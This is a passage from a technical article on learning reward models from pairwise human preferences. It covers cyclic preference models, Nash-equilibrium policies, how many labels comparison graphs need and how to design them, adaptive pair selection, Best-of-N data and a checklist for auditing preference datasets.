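where v_i and v_j are vectors and W is a fixed matrix that makes the last term change sign when i and j swap places. An outstanding response can simply have a high r. In practice, the researchers limit r to a fixed range for numerical stability, so this works only if the range is large compared with the cyclic term.

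On artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle of three, the hybrid model learned faster than a General Preference Model with four coordinates. One with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle. On RewardBench 2, the differences were small:

| Model | 2-billion-parameter base | 8-billion-parameter base |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, better of two versions | 56.4% | 70.1% |
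| Hybrid model, better of two versions | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The General Preference Model's lead over Bradley–Terry on the original RewardBench largely disappeared here. The hybrid model's lead is also doubtful. Removing one of its components raised the average in 3 of 12 tests, once by 0.6 points, close to the hybrid's lead of 0.85 with the larger base. The researchers stress its results on questions with several equally good answers. The published percentages fit a set of 102 such questions, and with the larger base the hybrid got only one more right than Bradley–Terry did.

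The two parts don't fully separate scores from cycles either, because the cyclic term also contains score differences unless the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so some responses had a positive cyclic term against most others, as if they had a higher score. The size of the cyclic term therefore doesn't reliably measure how cyclic the preferences are.

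Policies trained with the hybrid model did better than these benchmark results suggest. With a 2-billion-parameter preference model, the full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 40.9% with Bradley–Terry and 42.1% with the General Preference Model. But the full method also changes the weights of the scores and the cyclic term between training rounds. In the first of three rounds, it doubles the weight of the scores and leaves out the cyclic term. In the next two, the cyclic term has 29% and 42% of its normal weight. The best results therefore came from training mostly on the scores, so they are weak evidence that representing cycles helped.

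### Choosing a mixture of responses

A model that predicts cycles doesn't say which response is best, because in a cycle none is. Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

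The solution is called a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the 60% cycle, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with equal probability. A policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C.

When the win rates in a cycle are unequal, the equilibrium mixture can give the smallest share to an option with a high average win rate. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. The equilibrium chooses A 33% of the time, B 50% and C 17%, although C's average win rate is 55%, equal to B's and well above A's 40%. C's strongest result is against A, and an opponent can avoid that loss by choosing B more often.

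When one response beats every other, a Nash policy always gives that response. In the example with five judges, it would always give A, whereas averaging favours B. It would do so even if A's majorities were only 51%, so a Nash policy does not in general preserve minority preferences. Xiao and colleagues propose a different target, in which each response's probability is the share of people who rank it first. For the five judges, this means giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. This target requires knowing each person's favourite among all the available responses.

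Most practical versions of the game add the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that this penalised game has the same solution as ordinary RLHF if the preferences come entirely from scores. The log-odds of y being preferred to y′ are then r(y) − r(y′), so the opponent's response y′ doesn't affect which y is best.

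They also analyse the case where the cyclic part is small. In a natural method that computes the equilibrium in rounds, the first round is approximately ordinary RLHF, with each response's reward equal to its average log-odds of being preferred to the starting model's responses. The second round adds a correction for the cyclic part, and later rounds change little. If cycles are weak, averaging therefore comes close to the Nash policy, and one more round closes most of the remaining gap.

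Koriyama and Liang question whether preparing for the strongest opponent is the right goal, since a language model has no opponent. This approach also takes more computation, because the system has to generate several responses per prompt in each round and compare them with one another. The guarantee in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* applies to the average of the policies from all T rounds and improves only as 1/√T, while its experiments used three rounds. In a cycle, the latest policy can keep shifting towards whichever response beats the current favourite.

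### Matching the method to the cause

If a cycle comes from the order in which the judge sees the responses, averaging over both orders should come first. A cyclic model trained on one order would learn the judge's position bias as if it were a preference.

Averaging works well for random mistakes. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, averaging uses all the labels efficiently, and a few contradictions rightly shrink the gaps between learned rewards. Repair can help when a judge occasionally makes large errors, because it stops a single bad verdict from pulling down a response that won all its other comparisons. The experiments above suggest that this benefit is small at best. Repeating the doubtful comparisons is safer than deleting them.

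A richer model is easier to justify when cycles come from one judge weighing several criteria, though asking for a separate judgement on each criterion may work better. The artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback would disappear if honesty and helpfulness were scored separately. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the two, but that decision would be explicit.

When people with consistent preferences disagree with each other, there is no single right ranking to find. Repair is the worst choice in this case because it hides the disagreement. Averaging produces a compromise that depends on how many labels each person provides, so the developer should at least balance the counts. A mixture is attractive where variety is acceptable, such as in creative writing. It makes less sense for dangerous requests, where answering a third of the time could be worse than always answering or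 always refusing.

Cycles that noise can't explain seem to be rare in judgements of general quality, so averaging with balanced label counts is the sensible default. A cyclic model is easiest to justify in areas such as moral dilemmas, but only if the data can show that the cycles are real.

### Can sparse data support a cyclic model?

With no further assumptions, preferences over N items have N − 1 free parameters for the scores and (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 for the cyclic part. With 10 responses, that is 9 for the scores and 36 for the cycles. With 1,000, it is 999 and 498,501. The cyclic count is the cycle rank of the complete graph, so identifying every cyclic term requires comparing every pair.

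Okahara and colleagues handle the extra parameters with a prior that pulls the cyclic terms strongly towards zero unless the data support them. They applied the model to dominance among animals. As with the penalties discussed earlier, the prior determines whatever the data leave open, so a small estimated cyclic part could mean either that there are no cycles or that nobody compared the pairs that would reveal them.

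Assuming that a ranking exists, without assuming scores, is not enough to fill in missing pairs. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) considers preferences that follow a ranking and need only satisfy a weak condition on win rates. If A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate over C must be at least the lower of the other two. With n items, even if the ranking is known, on the order of n² win probabilities can still vary independently between 50% and 100%. Labels on one of these pairs therefore provide no information about another, and the worst-case error does not shrink as n grows. Sparse data are useful only under stronger assumptions that connect the pairs.

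Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, assume that a few underlying factors explain most of the table of log-odds. This covers models like the General Preference Model with a limited number of coordinates. If all pairs are about equally likely to be compared and d is the average number of comparison partners per item, they prove that

average squared error in the win probabilities ≤ constant × C/√d,

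where C measures how complex the table is. No method can do better in general, apart from the constant. The result allows d to be as low as the order of log n, which is also about where a random graph becomes connected, so sparse data can in principle support a cyclic model.

Modelling cycles slows learning. With well-spread comparisons, doubling the number of labels per response halves the squared error of Bradley–Terry scores. Halving Lee and Chen's bound on squared error takes four times as many comparison partners per response. With 1,000 responses and 7 partners each, the bound is 0.38 without its constants, which is higher than the 0.25 maximum squared error from always guessing 50%.

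That drawback can be worth accepting in competitive games. Lee and Chen fitted their model to matches in StarCraft II, a strategy game where different tactics counter each other. In the version that predicted best, over 70% of triples broke the ordering rules that scores imply, although many of these triples conflicted only in how strongly one player was favoured over another and did not form cycles. The players belonged to one connected pool of opponents, whereas a typical prompt has only two labelled responses.

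Shared features can reduce the number of unknowns, as they do for scores. With 4,096 features, a linear score has 4,096 weights and a two-coordinate vector has 8,192. A completely general cyclic term would have about 8.4 million, far more than the 40,476 pairs in the NVIDIA dataset. A small vector model can be trained on isolated pairs and then predict cycles among responses that nobody has compared. But isolated pairs contain no evidence that any cycle exists, so these predictions would depend entirely on the model's assumption about how features combine. Checking them would require labels on all three pairs of at least some triples.

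## How many labels are needed, and for which pairs?

Suppose a developer wants a separate score for each of 1,000 responses to one prompt. Linking all the responses through comparisons takes at least 999 labels, one on each edge of a tree. If the pairs are chosen at random, it takes about n·log n/2 labels, or 3,450 for n = 1,000. Neither set of labels gives usable scores. A tree with one label per edge makes the score gap across every edge infinite. Random pairs need about 6,900 labels, twice as many, to give finite gaps, even if all the responses are equally good.

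### The cost of precision

In a well-connected graph of equally good responses with d labels each, the earlier approximation gives each estimated gap a variance of about 4 × (1/d + 1/d), or 8/d. Since each label involves two responses, n responses with d labels each take nd/2 labels in total. Combining these gives

labels needed = 4n / (standard error)².

| Goal for 1,000 responses | Average labels per response | Total labels |
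|---|---|---|
| Connected graph, well-chosen pairs | 2 | 999 |
| Connected graph, random pairs | 7 | 3,450 |
| Finite scores, random pairs | 14 | 6,900 |
| Standard error of 0.5 on each gap | 32 | 16,000 |
| Standard error of 0.2 on each gap | 200 | 100,000 |

With a standard error of 0.5, two responses with a true gap of 1 end up in the right order about 98% of the time. With a standard error of 0.2, a gap of 0.4 is enough for the same accuracy. Even the larger budget is far below the 499,500 labels needed to compare every pair once.

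If the responses belong to many prompts, each prompt needs its own graph. For a complete graph on n responses, the exact formula has n − 1 in place of n. A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires 16 labels for every response beyond the first. A hundred prompts with ten responses each would require 14,400 labels, and 500 prompts with two responses each would require 8,000, or 16 per pair. Three labels per pair, as in the NVIDIA dataset, give a standard error of about 1.15 when the two responses are equally good.

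Lopsided pairs increase the number of labels needed. When 95% of people agree about a pair, a label on it carries only about a fifth as much information as a label on an evenly split pair. Few random pairs are that lopsided, though. If the true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average information per label falls from 0.25 to about 0.18, and reaching a typical standard error of 0.5 takes about 22,000 labels instead of 16,000.

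Developers can also try to get more information from each judgement. Shah and colleagues prove that asking people to pick the best of several responses, instead of the better of two, reduces the achievable error by at most a constant factor. Under the Plackett–Luce model, picking the best of four equally good responses gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise labels, and adding more options never raises this above two. A full ranking of nine responses, like those collected for InstructGPT, gives as much information as about 12 pairwise labels, even though it orders 36 pairs.

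Response times are another possible source of information, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* ranks each annotator's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to assign larger reward gaps to the faster ones. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data.

### From responses to features

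When responses share features, the formula uses the number of features instead of the number of responses. If a linear reward has k features and the labelled pairs are evenly matched, the average variance of the estimated gaps is about 4k divided by the number of labels. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, about 66,000 labels are needed for a standard error of 0.5, and about 410,000 for 0.2.

For 1,000 responses, this is more labels than separate scores would need. But the number stays the same for a million responses, where separate scores would need 16 million labels. By this formula, the NVIDIA dataset's 121,000 labels would give a typical error of about 0.37, if a linear reward were correct and the labels were independent and came from evenly matched pairs.

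This average covers only pairs that resemble the labelled ones. The error can be much larger in a direction that rarely varies in the data, such as a change in length without a change in accuracy. The connectivity degree measures this effect. But pretraining may leave only a few directions that matter. If the developer knew the reward depended on 50 combinations of features, 800 labels would be enough for a standard error of 0.5.

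### New pairs or repeated labels?

The same 16,000 labels can cover many pairs once or a few pairs many times. In the table, every response is compared with the same number of partners, chosen at random except in the ring. Random graphs of this kind are almost always expanders when each response has at least three partners.

| Partners per response | Distinct pairs | Labels per pair | Standard error | Cycle rank |
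|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one ring) | 1,000 | 16 | 7.9 for opposite responses | 1 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 8 | 0.61 | 1,001 |
| 8 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.54 | 3,001 |
| 32 | 16,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 15,001 |

Increasing the number of partners per item from two to four helps a lot, but further increases help little. Eight partners with four labels each is a good compromise because it loses little precision and the repeated labels show how often people disagree about the same pair, which a test for contradictions needs. The case for labeling new pairs instead is stronger when a reward model has shared features, because a repeated label adds information only about a direction in feature space that the data already cover.

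Giving every response the same number of labels also helps. Osting and colleagues show that in a random design the spectral gap is close to the number of labels on the least-compared response. For 16,000 random pairs among 1,000 responses, their formula gives about 13 labels for that response, although the average is 32. The standard error of the estimated difference between two responses is about 0.8 if each has 13 labels and would be about 0.5 if each had 32.

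### References, bridges and spare edges

Comparing every response with a common reference is convenient because annotators get to know the reference and new responses are easy to add. With 16 labels on each of 999 edges, the standard error of the estimated reward difference between two other responses is 0.71 if the reference is about as good as they are, and 1.6 if it beats each of them 95% of the time. The comparison graph is also a star, so its cycle rank is zero and labels on different pairs can't contradict each other.

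Using ten references of varied quality avoids most of these problems. Comparing the other 990 responses with all ten takes 9,900 pairs, which raises the cycle rank from 0 to 8,901. Spreading 16,000 labels over these pairs still gives a standard error of about 0.70 when the paired responses are evenly matched. After a few labels, the developer can also use each response's remaining comparisons on the references closest to it in quality.

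Linking separate clusters is the improvement that needs the fewest labels. Suppose annotators have compared 500 responses from one language model with each other, and done the same for 500 from a second model. If L labels compare evenly matched responses across the two groups, the standard error of the overall difference between the groups is about 2/√L. With 100 such labels it is 0.2, which raises the standard error for a pair with one response from each group only from 0.5 to 0.54. These labels use less than 1% of the budget, but they should cover many different responses so that the comparison between groups doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

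American college football has the same problem, because teams play mostly within their own conference and so form clusters with few games between them. Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, studied the 2011–12 schedule and proposed alternatives that were significantly more informative with the same number of games. They argue that simply scheduling more games between conferences would improve the rankings. On a dataset of film ratings, they also found that a few well-chosen comparisons could add a lot of information.

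Every edge beyond a tree adds a loop in which a contradiction could show up, but detecting one takes repeated labels. By the earlier calculation, about 200 labels on one triple give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% cycle. Ten such triples would use 2,000 labels, and if 2% of all triples were cyclic, the chance that any of the ten was cyclic would be only 18%. A test that uses all the loops in the graph at once is therefore better for finding rare cycles. Concentrating labels on a few triples makes sense when the developer already suspects that certain responses form a cycle.

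### Choosing the next pair

All of these designs fix the pairs in advance. Adaptive methods choose each pair or batch based on what earlier pairs have covered or shown.

The simplest adaptive method chooses each new pair based on which items have already been compared, without using the answers. At each step it finds the pattern of errors that the existing labels constrain least, which is the eigenvector for the spectral gap, and compares the two items that differ most in that pattern. If few comparisons link two groups of items, the method picks one item from each group.

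Osting and colleagues tested this greedy method on 16 simulated items and on real judgements of video and image quality. It beat random selection when few pairs had labels, but once the graph was dense, random selection without repeats did about as well. For small sets, they recommend starting with the greedy method and then switching to random pairs, after about 60 of the 120 possible pairs in the case of 16 items. Randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the simulated answers narrowed the differences between the methods. For very large sets, they recommend plain random selection because it takes little computation and many annotators can work in parallel.

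Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, added a method that uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. It starts from a bell-shaped prior on the scores and updates it after each label. For every possible next pair, it computes how far each of the two answers would move the distribution of scores, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averages the two changes, weighted by each answer's probability. It then selects the pair with the largest expected change.

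In their formula, a pair scores highly if the effective resistance between its items is large and their predicted gap is small. A large resistance means that the existing labels provide little information about how the items compare, and a small gap means that either item could plausibly be preferred. Calculating the score from scratch for every pair is slow, but each new label changes the Laplacian in a simple way, which allows a faster calculation that gives exactly the same choices. In a simulation with 32 items, this cut the running time from 29 minutes to half a second.

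Both methods beat random selection in simulations and on real judgements of images and videos, and the one that uses answers did slightly better. That method also did significantly better than random selection at ranking 491 documents by reading difficulty. For the image and video data, accuracy was measured against the ranking from all the collected labels, so these tests show how quickly a method reaches that ranking, not whether the ranking is right. A few wrong answers at the start sometimes made the method that uses answers do worse than the one that ignores them.

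### Adaptive selection for reward models

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied the same idea to reward models for language, using the reward model's last hidden layer as the features. Each label adds p(1 − p)·ddᵀ to the information matrix, where d is the difference between the two responses' features. Their preferred rule, D-optimality, chooses the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of this matrix, because a larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights.

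To apply the rule to the earlier example with length and accuracy, suppose the data contain 100 evenly matched labels, all on pairs where one response is one unit longer and one point more accurate than the other. The determinant is zero because the two features differ in the same proportion in every pair.

| Next label | Determinant afterwards |
|---|---|
| Longer and more accurate against shorter and less accurate, evenly matched | 0 |
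| Longer and less accurate against shorter and more accurate, 95% agreement | 4.75 |
| Longer and less accurate against shorter and more accurate, evenly matched | 25 |

A lopsided pair in a new direction is therefore worth more than an even pair in a familiar one.

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied the labels. D-optimality and a version that also accounts for past labels gave the best and most stable results. Both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining, and every rule did better when it could compare responses to different prompts.

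A rule that picked the pairs with the closest predicted scores was less reliable. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the informative pairs. That is correct when each answer has its own separate score, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. When the reward is computed from features, however, near-ties often have nearly identical features, so they reveal little about the weights. If a single feature determines the reward, the information about its weight is proportional to gap² × p(1 − p), which is largest at a gap of 2.4, where 92% of people agree. The similarity of features in near-ties may also explain why the near-tie rule gained the most from comparing answers to different prompts, since two equally good answers to different questions can still have very different features.

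The information matrix is an approximation that treats the features as fixed, while a real network's features change during training. Liu, Shi and Sun note that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are for deep reward models. They also describe a broader version of the problem in which the developer chooses both the pair and the annotator, so that experts judge the comparisons where their expertise helps most.

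### Do the savings last?

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in annotated data. Thirty open models answered each prompt, and an ensemble estimated each response's reward and its uncertainty. The system then chose one pair per prompt for an AI judge to compare, and updated the ensemble after each batch. With the best selection rules, models trained on as little as one sixth of the annotated data matched or beat models trained on standard datasets.

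Those rules select pairs with a large gap in quality. One draws random rewards from the ensemble's estimates and pairs the highest with the lowest, while the other picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. Dueling-bandit methods, which mostly concentrate on responses that seem good, did worse than random selection. So a rule can be efficient at finding the best response and still produce poor training data. The results also depend on the pool. Thirty models of very different ability produce many pairs with large gaps, but a developer sampling from a single policy may have far fewer.

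Other results are less encouraging:

- *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a two-stage rule based on the policy's uncertainty and the predicted reward gap. The policy generated fresh responses throughout training, and random selection with the same number of labels was hard to beat.
- Chen and colleagues tested selection by expected information on their six grid-world tasks, and on none of them was it clearly better than random pairs. The smallest p-value was 0.26.

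*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) suggests one reason for the mixed results. Prompt routing means deciding which AI model should answer each prompt. In simulations, adaptive selection helped most when the researchers fitted each pair of models separately. When a joint Bradley–Terry fit shared information across all pairs, the advantage was often modest. A reward model with shared features already carries information from one pair to another, so adaptive selection has less to add.

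Adaptive selection is therefore most likely to help when labels are expensive, the pool of responses is varied and the starting graph is poor. Label-free rules, such as equal counts and bridges between clusters, are safer because they don't depend on the current reward model being roughly right. Under any rule, it makes sense to label some random pairs as well, because they provide a fair test set and may reveal errors in pairs that adaptive selection would skip because the model's predictions are too confident.

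### What Best-of-N does to the graph

Many developers let the pipeline that generates responses choose the pairs. In Best-of-N data, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best as the preferred response. The rejected response is either the worst of the rest or one picked from them at random. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) first derives the reward a model learns from a simplified version of this data, in which the rejected response is a separate random draw. The learned reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability of being the best of N and its probability under the language model. This reward ranks all responses correctly, but the gaps between them grow roughly in proportion to N, while the comparisons concentrate on the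 best responses.

The table applies their formulas to ten responses that the language model gives equally often.

| N | Learned gap between the second-best and sixth-best | Comparisons that include the best response | Comparisons between two of the bottom five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.90 | 42% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 9.3 | 84% | 0.0007% |

As N grows, the graph approaches a star centred on the best response. If the rejected response is the worst of N, the graph shrinks to a single edge between the best and the worst. Pairs with larger gaps are easier to rank correctly with few labels, but the connectivity degree can fall exponentially with N. The pipeline, rather than the strength of people's preferences, also determines the size of the gaps, so a developer who changes N should expect to retune the penalty τ in policy training.

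In the versions developers use, the preferred response is always the better of the two. If the judge is consistent, the win graph has no cycles, and the gaps between separate scores would be infinite. Pukdee and colleagues show that if rewards are limited to a fixed range, the result approaches the simplified version as N grows.

They tested the trade-off on artificial data. With few training pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 was at least as accurate, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. They then used prompts from UltraFeedback, with an existing reward model as the judge. In this test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and the smaller N never overtook the larger one. They suggest that connectivity mattered less because the test pairs did not cover all kinds of responses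 evenly.

Fewer training pairs doesn't necessarily mean less work for annotators. Finding the best of N responses by knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues put the number at about log₂N, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs require 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 for the ordinary pairs. A larger N saves effort only if the judge can pick out the best response at a glance, as may be possible with images. If annotators run a tournament, the developer should keep all 15 results, since together they connect all 16 responses.

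The learned gap between two responses also depends on how many of the language model's other responses fall between them in quality. The researchers therefore recommend generating more responses between those that are most important to tell apart. They tested this with N = 4 by changing how often responses of different quality appeared. On safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on school maths problems, where the language model's responses were already strong.

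### Responses that share a beginning

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, change how the responses themselves are related. A language model normally writes each response from scratch, which they call a chain. In their method, responses branch from one another to form a tree of text, so two may share an opening paragraph and then diverge. The comparison graph need not be a tree, since annotators can compare any two complete responses.

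One theory describes a reward model as a network of responses with two kinds of links. Some links connect responses that people compared, and others connect responses that pretraining leads the model to treat alike. The model estimates the reward gap between two responses by following a path through both kinds of links, and uncertainty accumulates along the path much like electrical resistance.

Qiu and colleagues derive bounds on this uncertainty for large datasets. How the bounds for trees and chains compare depends on how varied the responses are and how reliable the similarity links are. When responses are very diverse and the links are unreliable, the bound for trees is lower by a factor of (log D)^(1−α)/log log D, where D is the number of labels and α, between 0 and 1, describes the diversity. When responses are equally diverse but the links are almost perfectly reliable, the bound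 for chains is lower by a factor of (log D)^(2α/(2+α)). In the other cases, the two bounds are of the same order.

These factors are small for realistic datasets. With 20,000 labels and α = 0.5, trees are ahead by a factor of about 1.4 in the first case, and chains are ahead by about 2.5 in the second. The bounds leave out constants that could easily be larger than these factors, so the theory gives a reason to try trees but doesn't predict which method will perform better.

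The tree method performed best in the experiments. GPT-4 labeled about 20,000 pairs per task for each method, and the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on the resulting rewards. GPT-4 also judged the trained models' responses.

| Task | Win rate of tree over chain |
|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% |
| School maths problems | 63% |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% |
| Average | 65% |

The two methods drew their pairs from similar numbers of responses per prompt, so the advantage probably doesn't come from trees reusing each response in more comparisons. It may instead come from the shared opening, which could cancel out of the comparison and leave a clearer signal about the part that differs. But GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, so any bias it has could have influenced both the training and the result.

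Trees can also reduce reading time. If annotators skip the shared opening, they have 21% less text to read on average, although the reduction was close to zero for dialogue summaries.

### Checking a finished dataset

A developer can check a finished dataset in four steps, treating the responses to each prompt as a separate graph. The order matters because the later checks are hard to interpret if an earlier one fails.

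1. **Components.** Count the components of the comparison graph. If there is more than one, label some pairs that link them before buying any other labels.
2. **Strong components.** Check whether the win graph is strongly connected. If it isn't, find the groups that never lost to the rest and collect more labels between them and the others, preferably on close matches.
3. **Weakest bridge.** Weight each edge by its Fisher information and find the eigenvector that belongs to the spectral gap. Its positive and negative entries divide the responses into two groups. Add up the weights of the edges between the groups. A total of 4, for example, means a standard error of at least 0.5 for any gap across the divide.
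4. **Cycle rank.** Calculate edges minus nodes plus components. If the answer is zero, a perfect fit is no evidence that the preferences are consistent. If it is positive, check that the loops include the comparisons that matter and that those pairs have repeated labels.

When each prompt has only one labelled pair, the graph passes the first check, but its only edge is a bridge and its cycle rank is zero. The developer then has to apply the first three checks to the features, by asking whether the compared differences cover every direction that matters, whether the best-fitting weights are finite, and which combination of weights has the largest error. The fourth check can't be applied to the features in this way, because a cycle can appear only if people compare more than two responses to the same prompt.
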